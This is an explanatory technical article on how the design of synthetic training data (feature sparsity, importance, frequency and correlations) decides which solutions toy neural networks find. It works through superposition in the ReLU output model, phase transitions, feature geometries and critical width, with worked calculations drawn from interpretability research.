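# How the design of synthetic training data decides which solutions toy networks find

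## What a toy network is and what its designer chooses

A toy network is a neural network small enough to analyse completely. Researchers train it on artificial data generated by a rule they wrote, then work out how the trained network does its task. They use toy networks because large models are much harder to analyse. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. People choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the computation that the trained weights carry out, and in a large language model nobody can simply read it off. Trying to recover that computation is called mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the study of a model's internal computations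 in relation to its behaviour.

Shrinking the network lets a researcher inspect every weight. Writing the data-generating process, the random procedure that produces the inputs and labels, matters at least as much. The researcher then knows the features, which are the underlying variables from which the procedure builds each input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason such networks can be studied at all. Ordinary models have no ground truth about the features, whereas in a toy network "we do know what the features are". Knowing the features also settles a problem of definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, a definition that is hard to apply when those factors are unknown. In a toy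 network, the features are the variables the designer specified.

Synthetic datasets for testing interpretability methods typically lack the hierarchical, multi-scale structure of natural data, as Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) point out in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*.

### The ReLU output model

The standard example comes from Elhage and colleagues. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its firing probability, the chance that it is non-zero, is therefore p = 1 − S. The network compresses the n numbers into a hidden vector h of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

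h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction in the hidden space along which the network writes feature i, so that h is the sum of all the columns, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The transpose Wᵀ reads the values back out along the same directions. The bias b adds one adjustable number per feature, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero. Training minimises a weighted squared error:

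L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature of importance 1 adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error on a feature of importance 0.1.

Without the final ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the m most important features and lose the rest. Adding the ReLU makes a different kind of solution possible. Researchers still use variations of this model. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and gives each its own firing probability.

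### Reading the weights

The matrix W is hard to interpret directly because rotating the hidden space changes its entries but not the network's outputs. Researchers therefore look at WᵀW, an n-by-n matrix that rotation does not change. Its diagonal entry for feature i is the squared length of column Wᵢ. Its entry for a pair i and j is the dot product of their columns, which is the fraction of feature j's value that is added to the output for feature i before the bias and ReLU.

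Elhage and colleagues give an example with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. In the naive solution, the five most important features each get their own dimension and the other fifteen are left out, so WᵀW has ones in the first five diagonal places and zeros everywhere else. The bias is zero for the five represented features and equals the average value for each of the others, which is the best constant guess. The length of each column of W also shows which features the network represents, since it is close to 1 for those features and close to 0 for the rest.

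Column lengths can also show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. One training run in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) put 32 features of declining importance into 8 dimensions. The columns for the ten least important features shrank to nearly nothing, and the network represented the other 22 well. Only eight directions can be mutually perpendicular in eight dimensions, so some of those 22 must overlap. Representing extra features through overlapping directions is called superposition. It causes interference, the effect of one active feature on the output for another whose direction overlaps with it.

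Two features in one dimension are enough to see both. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions and h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the negative output to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are active at 0.8, h is zero and so are both outputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active at once, so its error depends on how often that happens. A linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

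Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. This can happen even when the feature directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular directions that lie along two neurons and are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and there is no superposition.

In a network trained on natural text or images, researchers don't know the features or their directions in advance and have to estimate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dictionary's total activity, and the penalty keeps most entries at zero for any one input. Barez and colleagues report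 that often fewer than half of the entries recur when the same SAE is trained from a different random seed.

### What the designer sets

With the architecture fixed, most of what remains to decide about a toy experiment concerns the data and the loss.

- Firing probability. A feature might fire in one example out of twenty, as a stand-in for something like a dog's head, which most positions in most images do not contain.
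- Importance. Elhage and colleagues often use a declining schedule such as Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, under which each feature counts 70% as much as the one before. Because this number is separate from p, a feature can be rare and important, or common and nearly worthless.
- Correlations. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in pictures of animals. To imitate that, the designer lets a single random draw decide whether the whole bundle is zero.
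- Labels and loss. The target need not be the input itself. Elhage and colleagues also train networks to output the absolute value of each feature, on inputs that range from −1 to 1.
- Predictive cues. In a classification task the designer can plant several cues and set how reliable and how easy to learn each one is. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, builds cues from parity: whether the number of ones in a hidden half of a string of bits is odd or even. If the parity disagrees with the label in a tenth of the examples, the cue is 90% predictive. A longer string makes it harder to learn.
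- Variety of examples. The same rule can generate a fixed set that training repeats or a fresh batch at every step. With Paren's usual settings, 10,000 steps of 256 examples each, training passes over a set of 8,000 examples about 320 times.

Tasks that depend on order and context need a network that handles sequences, usually a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, and its attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give the other positions (in language models, only the earlier ones) and adds a weighted mix of their information to the vector at the current position.

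An induction head is an attention head that has learned to copy. After a sequence such as A, B, …, A, it finds the earlier A and predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this mechanism takes two layers. A head in the first layer tags each token with the identity of the token before it, so a head in the second layer can find the token that came after A. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports this arrangement in a toy transformer and notes that large language models have it too.

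### Same score, different solution

A network's "solution" here means the mechanism its weights implement. The loss measures only how well the network does on its training distribution, so quite different solutions can reach about the same loss. The designer may have made them equally good without noticing.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately used training data that two different rules could fit. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Every true string was properly nested, and every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. All 270 scored at least 99% on new strings from the same distribution, so that score could not show which rule a network had learned.

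An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, could tell the networks apart. Li and colleagues used a thousand strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as a closing parenthesis followed by an opening one. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, and another rejected most of them. A third, smaller group judged strings by the first symbol alone. That rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so these networks cannot have relied on it in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar inputs. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. With two or three layers, the outcome varied with the training settings and the random seed, as one would expect when the data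 do not determine which rule a network learns.

The other way to tell solutions apart is to inspect the network. Li and colleagues used attention patterns on ordinary training strings to predict which rule a network would follow on the test strings. But when they disabled the heads with nesting-like patterns, they found that some types of these heads worked against the nesting rule. The patterns helped predict the rule but were poor evidence of how the network carried it out.

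The random start can matter even when the data favour one solution. For one set of five-neuron networks, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies at each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. They say the typical copy was often similar, but a published picture of a toy solution may show the best of many runs.

### Two senses of "shortcut"

A shortcut is a solution that scores well on the training distribution without performing the computation the task was meant to elicit. Researchers use the word for two different situations.

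In the first kind of shortcut, the network relies on a cue that fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word this way in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, whose best-known example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. They also trained a three-layer toy network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions no longer matched the categories. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training pictures, and nothing in the data marked shape as the rule the designer intended. An out-of-distribution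 test exposes this kind of shortcut if someone thinks of the right test.

In the second sense, the network reaches a low loss without performing the computation the designer wanted to study. No cue has to fail, and the outputs may be fine. Elhage and colleagues encountered this when they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their model, hoping to study neurons that do non-linear work, which rebuilding the input does not require. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive, which moved the neurons into the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. When they removed the biases but supplied enough features, the network imitated a bias by averaging over many features. They called the problem a significant mark against their hidden-layer model and changed the target to the absolute value, which the network cannot compute if all its hidden neurons behave linearly.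 The question of whether a network performs the computation attributed to it also applies to the compressed computation model, a toy network that seemed to compute more functions than it has neurons. In both cases, a test on new inputs may not reveal the problem, and the researcher has to look at the weights.

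## Sparsity: how often each feature is active

When two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, the ReLU network makes errors only if both are active. If each feature is active independently with probability p, that happens in a fraction p² of the examples, which is a quarter of them at p = 0.5 but one in ten thousand at p = 0.01. Leaving a feature out causes an error whenever that feature is active, which is in a fraction p of the examples. As features become rarer, both kinds of error decrease, but the error from sharing decreases much faster.

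### Sorting the loss by the number of active features

Elhage and colleagues make this argument general by splitting the loss of the ReLU output model according to how many features are active. With n features that all fire with probability p,

L = pⁿLₙ + … + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + (1 − p)ⁿL₀

Here Lₖ is the loss on inputs with exactly k active features, summed over every choice of k features. Each additional active feature brings another factor of p, so L₀ and L₁ dominate when p is small enough. On an all-zero input, each output is ReLU(bᵢ), so L₀ penalises only positive biases.

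The interesting term is L₁. If feature i is the only active one, the network can make two kinds of error:

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ Iᵢ (xᵢ − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ))² dxᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)² dxᵢ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first sum is the error on the active feature, which the network can bring to zero by giving that feature a column of length 1 and no bias. The second sum is the interference from feature i in the outputs for all the inactive features. Those outputs should all be zero. If the columns Wᵢ and Wⱼ point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. Negative interference of any size therefore adds no error when only one feature is active.

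Positive interference increases the loss, but a negative bias can remove the interference if it is small. Suppose Wⱼ·Wᵢ is 0.1. A bias of −0.1 on output j keeps that output at zero for every value of xᵢ up to 1. The same bias makes output j 0.1 too low when feature j is active, which the network can partly correct by lengthening Wⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks in which the interference term is Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², so a negative dot product adds as much to the loss as a positive one. A linear network therefore keeps only its m most important features. A well-trained linear model reaches this same solution at every sparsity, so rare features alone are not enough to produce superposition.

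When two or more features are active, the ReLU removes less of the interference. Active features interfere with each other, and the ReLU can't remove this because their outputs are supposed to be positive. Small amounts of interference from several active features can also add up on the output of an inactive one. How much this matters depends on n as well as p. With 20 features at p = 0.05, two or more are active in about 26% of the examples. With 400 features at the same p, an average of 20 are active at once, and inputs with a single active feature practically never occur. Elhage and colleagues point out that features in trained networks often form small groups and interfere only within their group. For a group of two, it matters only whether both features are active, which happens in one example out of 400 at p = 0.05.

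### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and a one-dimensional hidden vector, can be solved exactly. The features are independent and equally important. Each is active with probability p and, when active, has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

One option is W = [1, 0], which keeps the first feature and ignores the second. The first comes back perfectly. For the second, the bias supplies the feature's average, p/2. The remaining error is the variance of the second feature:

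p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is W = [1, −1] with no bias. The reconstruction is exact unless both features are active. If both are, and x₁ is the larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each is too low by x₂. The squared errors add up to twice the square of the smaller value. The smaller of two independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1 has density 2(1 − t), so its mean square is

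∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

and the total cost is p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3. Superposition wins when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7, about 0.57.

At p = 0.05, ignoring a feature adds about 0.0160 to the loss, while sharing adds about 0.0008, a factor of 19 less. At p = 0.9, sharing is worse, adding 0.27 compared with 0.0975 for ignoring. The threshold is surprisingly high, since a feature can be active in half of all examples and still be worth putting in superposition.

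The comparison favors the ignoring solution, which has a fitted bias while the sharing solution has none. If neither has a bias, ignoring has a loss of p/3, and sharing has the lower loss at every p below 1. If both have the best possible bias, the crossover rises from 4/7 to about 0.63. A small positive bias helps the sharing solution because its outputs are too low whenever both features fire. At p = 4/7 the best bias is about 0.11, which reduces the loss from sharing from 0.109 to 0.096. Training can also rescale W, which could raise the crossover further. The crossover also depends on the distribution of feature values. In the on/off version that Shi and colleagues use, both outputs are wrong by 1 when the features coincide, so sharing has a loss of 2p², compared with p for dropping a feature without a bias, and the threshold is 1/2. None of this affects the conclusion for rare features,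 but the 4/7 threshold is specific to the original setup.

At the crossover the best solution jumps from one set of weights to the other. Elhage and colleagues compared such closed-form losses with trained networks, ten for each setting, discarding the one with the highest loss and averaging the rest. The trained networks showed a similarly sharp change. (They varied the relative importance of the two features as well, which moves the boundary.)

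### Pairs, pentagons and other shapes

With more features the network has more ways of sharing. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features, of declining importance, and two hidden dimensions at three levels of sparsity:

- At S = 0, where every feature is always active, the two most important features got perpendicular directions and the network ignored the other three.
- At S = 0.8 the network represented the four most important features as two opposite pairs, with the pairs at right angles to each other. It still left out the fifth.
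- At S = 0.9 it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

Going from four features to five introduces positive interference, which going from two to four does not. Four directions can fit in a plane with no two less than 90 degrees apart, so the two-pair solution has no positive interference. Adding a fifth direction makes some unavoidable. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each active feature adds 31% of its value to the output for each of its two neighbours. Its dot products with the other two features are negative. Once features are rare enough, the network learns this solution despite the positive interference, which it reduces with slightly negative biases.

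To remove differences in importance, Elhage and colleagues trained larger models with n = 400 identical features and m = 30 hidden dimensions, and varied only the sparsity. They calculated the number of dimensions per feature by dividing m by the sum of all the squared column lengths, which roughly equals the number of represented features. As the data got sparser, the result stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly. They call these "sticky" points. At 1/2 the features formed opposite pairs, with two features to a dimension. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive interference with one another. Opposite pairs reach that limit, which is probably a large part of why this arrangement persists.

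They then looked at features one by one, using a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the column Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with no overlaps gets 1. Each member of an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The trained features' values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). The fraction is the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by its number of corners. A network with 30 dimensions contains many such shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere.

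These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electric charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. If the represented features all have length 1 and no bias, minimising L₁ is a version of that problem with an unusual repulsive force. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain why the fractions are discrete. They study the m-by-m matrix WWᵀ, which describes how the feature columns spread over the hidden space. An eigenspace of this matrix is a set of directions that it stretches by the same factor. They prove that once a toy model has used up its capacity, each feature lies entirely within one eigenspace, and features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. The stretching factor is 3/2 for a triangle of unit columns and 2 for an opposite pair, and Dᵢ is the inverse of that factor, 2/3 or 1/2.

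Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. It comes from identical, independent features, which natural data are unlikely to contain.

### Thousands of features at once

In a large network many features are active on every input, so the argument about a single active feature no longer applies directly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds on how much superposition can reduce the loss in a related model with equally important features. They replace the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube, which shrinks small interference much more than values near 1 (0.1 becomes 0.001). With d hidden dimensions and no overlaps, the network can reduce the loss by an amount of order pd, and a linear network can do no better. With overlaps and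 the power k, the reduction can reach order pdᵏ when p is below about d⁻ᵏ and there are more than dᵏ features. For a cube and ten dimensions, that is up to a hundred times the reduction without overlaps, ignoring constants. For a broad class of value distributions, the reduction can never exceed order d, so the advantage over a solution without overlaps is at most of order 1/p and disappears as the data become dense. Between these extremes there is a gap between their upper and lower bounds, and their simulations do not settle how large the reduction can be.

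Guo, Liu and Gore give the fullest account of the ReLU model itself in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They trained models with up to tens of thousands of equally important features. In the runs discussed here, every feature was active with the same probability, p = Ē/n, where Ē is the mean number of active features per input and n is the number of features. Active values ranged from 0 to 2.

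In narrow networks the features split into two groups. The represented features had columns of substantial, roughly equal length, and the others had columns close to zero. Every feature had the same statistics, so nothing in the data distinguished the groups. As the width m grew, the represented group grew until it included every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore call these regimes partial and full representation, and they call the width at which full representation begins the critical width, m*. Even in partial representation there was superposition, because the number of represented features was always greater than m. The represented fraction rose continuously to 1, in contrast to the jump in the two-feature case.

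Networks drop some features because of crosstalk, the summed interference from the other active features. With far more features than dimensions, the mean squared overlap between columns of equal length can't be much below 1/m. If the network represents every feature, the crosstalk on each output therefore has a variance of about 4Ē/3m, where 4/3 is the mean square of an active value. For Ē = 50 and m = 100, its standard deviation is about 0.8, nearly as large as the average active value of 1. At m = 1,000 it is about 0.25. Dropping a feature adds about 4p/3 to the loss at any width, but in a narrow network the reduced crosstalk on the remaining features more than makes up for it.

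Balancing the two costs gives

m* ~ Ē log(n/Ē)

For n = 10,000 and Ē = 50, each feature is active in one example out of 200, and the formula gives 50 × ln 200, or about 265. That would put about 38 features into each dimension. The ~ in the formula omits a constant factor, so 265 gives only the order of magnitude of the width. Guo, Liu and Gore derive a factor for very large, very sparse systems, and it equals 1 for their data. But in the same derivation m* rises with the spread of the active values, whereas in the trained networks it falls. For n = 10,000 and Ē = 50, they treat widths of 350 and more as full representation, which matches the formula's order of magnitude.

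The formula is more useful for comparisons. It shows that the width a network needs depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. Doubling the number of active features to 100 raises the estimate from 265 to about 460, while doubling the total number of features to 20,000 and keeping 50 active raises it only to about 300.

The loss also behaves differently on the two sides. Well below the critical width, most of it comes from dropped features. The loss per feature is then roughly 4Ē/3n, which grows in proportion to Ē and hardly depends on m. For the worked case that is about 0.0067. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from crosstalk and is roughly

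2σ²Ē² log(n/Ē) / (mn)

where σ² is the variance of the active values, 1/3 here. It falls as 1/m and grows almost as the square of Ē. At m = 1,000 it comes to about 0.0009. So making such a network wider brings little improvement at first, and a steady improvement once every feature has a place.

In the trained networks, dropped features usually ended up with a negative bias instead of their average value. Their output is then stuck at zero, because the ReLU is flat there and training has no gradient to move it back. The extra loss is only of order p², which is negligible at p = 0.005 but would not be at p = 0.5.

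Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives nearly the same width. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) adopts a capacity from this field of 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, which rearranges to exactly Ē ln(n/Ē) with a factor of 1. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study on/off features that fire at random, with columns that are spread out evenly enough. They prove that, with high probability, the ReLU readout identifies exactly which features are active, as long as their expected number is at most of order d/log n in d dimensions. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of active features, the number drops to around √d, so the higher limit depends on the synthetic data's assumption of random firing. These proofs concern what suitable weights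 can do, while Guo, Liu and Gore show that training finds such weights.

### Why one setting is not enough

Training at a single firing probability reveals only one phase. In the five-feature experiment, a network trained on dense data keeps the top two features and discards the rest. At S = 0.8 the features it keeps form opposite pairs, and at S = 0.9 they form a pentagon. Any one of these results is accurate for its own network but doesn't describe well what the architecture does in general. A claim about the mechanism therefore needs a sweep over p, and preferably over the ratio of features to dimensions as well.

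*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* includes such a sweep, with 20 hidden dimensions, between 20 and 160 equally important features, seven levels of sparsity and three random seeds for each combination. With 40 features, 74% were already in superposition at S = 0.3. With 80 or 160 features, none were in superposition at S = 0.3 and about half were at S = 0.6. The paper also reports that all 160 features had a dimension of their own at S = 0, which is impossible in 20 dimensions. This happens because its formula for Dᵢ omits the rescaling to length 1 in Elhage and colleagues' definition, so a feature whose column has nearly vanished can still score close to 1. The features counted as having their own dimension must therefore include many that the network had dropped.

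At the sparsest setting, S = 0.99, all 160 features had long columns, and each overlapped slightly with very many others. The sweep's author treats this as a possible third regime, and it looks a lot like full representation. For n = 160, Ē log(n/Ē) is about 24 at S = 0.95 and about 7 at S = 0.99, so a 20-dimensional network would cross the critical width between those two settings. However, the formula is meant for much larger networks, and the match may be partly luck.

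Sparse runs also need longer training. In the same sweep, a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions did not need superposition, yet after 1,500 steps 82% of its features appeared to be in superposition at S = 0.99, and 8% at S = 0.95. After 8,000 steps, none did. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so its column converges slowly, and an undertrained network can easily be mistaken for one that has learned an interesting mechanism.

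Weight decay, a standard training option that steadily shrinks the weights, can also move a network between phases, as firing probability does. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses it to control the degree of superposition in the same toy model. Two networks trained on identical data could therefore find different solutions if only one was trained with weight decay.

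## Importance and frequency: which features count most

The sweeps described so far changed the firing probability of every feature at once. A designer also has two ways to make some features count more than others. Raising a feature's importance increases the loss from errors on that feature without changing the data. Raising its firing probability changes the data, so the feature more often adds to the loss and coincides with other features.

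*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) groups rare and low-importance features together as ones that add less to the loss when put into superposition. Both kinds of feature do add less, but for different reasons. On inputs with a single active feature, the interference that feature i causes in output j is weighted in the loss by roughly pᵢIⱼ, where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i and Iⱼ is the importance of feature j. A feature's frequency therefore determines how often it interferes with others, while its importance determines how heavily the loss weights the interference it receives from them.

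Importance and frequency can have very different effects, as a model with two features and one dimension shows. The first feature has importance 1 and the second I₂, and they fire with probabilities p₁ and p₂. By the same calculation as before, dropping the second feature, with a fitted bias, adds I₂(p₂/3 − p₂²/4) to the loss, and sharing the dimension adds p₁p₂(1 + I₂)/6.

If both features have importance 1 and fire with probability 0.3, sharing is clearly better (0.030 against 0.078). Now make the second feature count for less:

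- With a tenth of the importance, dropping it adds 0.0078 and sharing adds 0.0165, so the best solution drops it.
- With a tenth of the frequency, dropping it adds 0.0098 and sharing adds 0.0030, so the best solution keeps it.

Making a feature ten times less important or ten times rarer reduces the loss from dropping it by roughly a factor of ten. But the rarer feature also coincides with the first one a tenth as often, so the loss from sharing falls just as much. With equal importances, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping whenever 4p₁ + 3p₂ < 4. As p₂ shrinks, this holds for any p₁ below 1, so rarity alone is never a reason to drop a feature in this small case.

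### The two-feature case with unequal importance

Now let both features fire with the same probability p and give the second an importance I of at most 1. Sharing has the lower loss when

p²(1 + I)/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4)

Multiplying by 12/p and collecting terms gives p(2 + 5I) < 4I, or

p < 2I/(1 + 2.5I)

At I = 1, the threshold is the 4/7, or about 0.57, found earlier. It falls to 0.16 at I = 0.1 and is close to 2I for very small I, so a feature with a hundredth of the importance is worth keeping only if the features fire less than about 2% of the time.

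Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by varying the second feature's importance, I, from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. They compared the same three weight settings: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. When I is above 1, the network should drop the first feature instead of the second, so the threshold formula applies with 1/I in place of I. The sharing region should therefore be symmetric on a logarithmic importance axis, reaching a firing probability of 0.57 where the importances are equal and 0.16 at both edges. At firing probabilities above 0.57, the best solution switches abruptly from one feature to the other as I passes 1. Their map has these three regions, one for each weight setting.

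One formula in the paper puts the importance inside the squared error, which squares the importance too. Reproducing the map with this formula as written would make an importance of 0.1 act as 0.01, and the threshold would be about 0.02 instead of 0.16.

As with equal importances, fitting the biases and column lengths raises the threshold a little, to roughly 0.17 at I = 0.1. For equal importances, Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, solved the model without biases but with free column lengths, and found a crossover at p ≈ 0.58. In that calculation, the alternative to sharing is merging the two features rather than dropping one. Both columns point the same way with length 1/√2, so each output is the average of the two inputs. The loss from merging is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one feature with a fitted bias. This is probably the "confused feature" regime that,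 according to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath found in an exact calculation for the bias-free model. With biases and unequal importances, dropping the less important feature gives a lower loss than merging.

### What a geometric schedule does

With more than a few features, Elhage and colleagues usually made importance decrease geometrically. They used Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ for 20 features in 5 dimensions and Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ for 80 features in 20 dimensions. Under the first schedule, importance halves about every two features, and the last feature is about 1/880 as important as the first. Under the second, importance halves every six or seven features, but there are more features, so the last is about 1/4,100 as important as the first. The five most important features hold 83% of the total importance in the smaller model, and the top twenty hold 88% in the larger one. These proportions are similar, so it is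 unsurprising that the larger model's results looked like a rescaled version of the smaller one's.

The two-feature formula predicts the order in which things happen as the data get sparser. Suppose each represented feature either has a dimension of its own or shares one with an opposite partner. To keep a sixth feature in five dimensions, two features have to share. The loss from sharing depends on the summed importance of the features that share, so the best choice is to pair the fifth with the sixth and leave the top four alone. Keeping a seventh then brings the fourth into sharing, and so on. Each step is the two-feature comparison again, with a smaller importance ratio:

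| Firing probability below | Feature newly kept | Feature no longer alone | Ratio of their importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 6th | 5th | 0.70 |
| 0.37 | 7th | 4th | 0.34 |
| 0.24 | 8th | 3rd | 0.17 |
| 0.14 | 9th | 2nd | 0.08 |
| 0.07 | 10th | 1st | 0.04 |

After that, each of the five dimensions holds a pair of features. An eleventh feature would cause positive interference, which the formula does not cover. For the 0.9 schedule in 20 dimensions, the corresponding thresholds fall from about 0.55 to 0.03.

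As the data got sparser, the trained networks first stored the less important features in opposite pairs, and the most important ones last. *Toy models of superposition simplified by hand* works through the smallest version, which has three features in two dimensions. If one feature matters more, it gets a dimension to itself and the other two share the second as an opposite pair.

### Dividing up the dimensions

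*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account of the three outcomes. It defines a feature's capacity as its share of the hidden dimensions, which is the same quantity as Dᵢ. The capacities can add up to at most the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if adding capacity would reduce the loss by more than this right up to a full dimension, and it gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less.

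Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that has to compute a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², from independent features with mean zero and variance one. The network has too few squaring neurons to give each feature its own. Here vᵢ plays the part of importance, and sparsity enters through the kurtosis k, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. For features that are uniform around zero when active, k = 1.8/p. For k above 3, the outcome depends on a single cutoff λ, which the capacity budget determines:

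- If vᵢ > λ, the feature gets its own dimension.
- If vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1), the network ignores it.
- If vᵢ lies in between, it shares.

When k is at most 3 (p is at least 0.6), each additional unit of capacity is worth more than the last. Each feature therefore gets either a whole dimension or none, and no two features share one.

With 20 features, 5 dimensions and p = 0.05, applying the 0.7 schedule to vᵢ gives k = 36. The three most important features each get their own dimension, the next eight share the remaining two dimensions, and the last nine get none.

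These counts do not carry over to the ReLU output model. In Scherlis and colleagues' task, vᵢ is a coefficient in the target rather than a weight on the error, so doubling it quadruples the loss from ignoring the feature. They trained both kinds of model and found that features share dimensions over a wider range of importances in the ReLU output model, with a large region where they stay at half a dimension. With six features in three dimensions, that model kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but this did not happen with six features in five dimensions. High importance therefore does not always give a feature its own dimension, and the thresholds in the table above are best read as an ordering.

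### Varying one feature among five

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of frequency without a schedule by changing how often a single feature appeared. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, all with p = 0.05, which form a regular pentagon. The other four features moved away from the chosen one when it became more frequent and closer to it when it became rarer. This fits the weights pᵢIⱼ, since a rare feature seldom disturbs its neighbours.

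The pentagon stretches smoothly until the varied feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, at p ≈ 0.02. The best arrangement then changes abruptly. The other four features form two opposite pairs, and the rare feature's column goes to zero.

In the two-feature case, rarity alone never justified dropping a feature. With five features in a plane it can, because a fifth direction makes positive interference unavoidable. The other four features then interfere with each other even when only one of them is active, and this happens equally often no matter how rare the fifth feature is. The benefit of keeping the fifth feature shrinks as it gets rarer, until the interference among the common features outweighs it.

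Each geometry has its own loss curve, and the best geometry changes where the two curves cross. Gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to the other, so many runs ended in the worse of the two. Elhage and colleagues therefore fitted each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. They report that models with two hidden dimensions were much harder to optimise than models with three. The failed runs were still useful because they showed how each curve continues past the crossing. At 2.5, the geometry with the lowest achievable loss changes abruptly, but a single training run near that point could end in either geometry.

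### Power-law frequencies

Guo, Liu and Gore kept all importances equal in the larger models of *Emergent phases of superposition* and let the firing probabilities fall as a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^(−ε). They held the average number of active features fixed while they varied ε, so only the unevenness of the probabilities changed. In the main runs, with 10,000 features and 10 active on average, ε = 0.2 makes the most common feature about six times as frequent as the rarest.

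Greater unevenness had two effects. The critical width, at which the network first represents every feature, went up. The loss went down.

The critical width rises because the network represents features roughly in order of frequency. The last features it represents are rarer than average, so dropping them adds little to the loss, and the network has to be wider before representing them reduces the total loss. In networks too narrow to represent every feature, the loss falls partly because the features they drop seldom occur.

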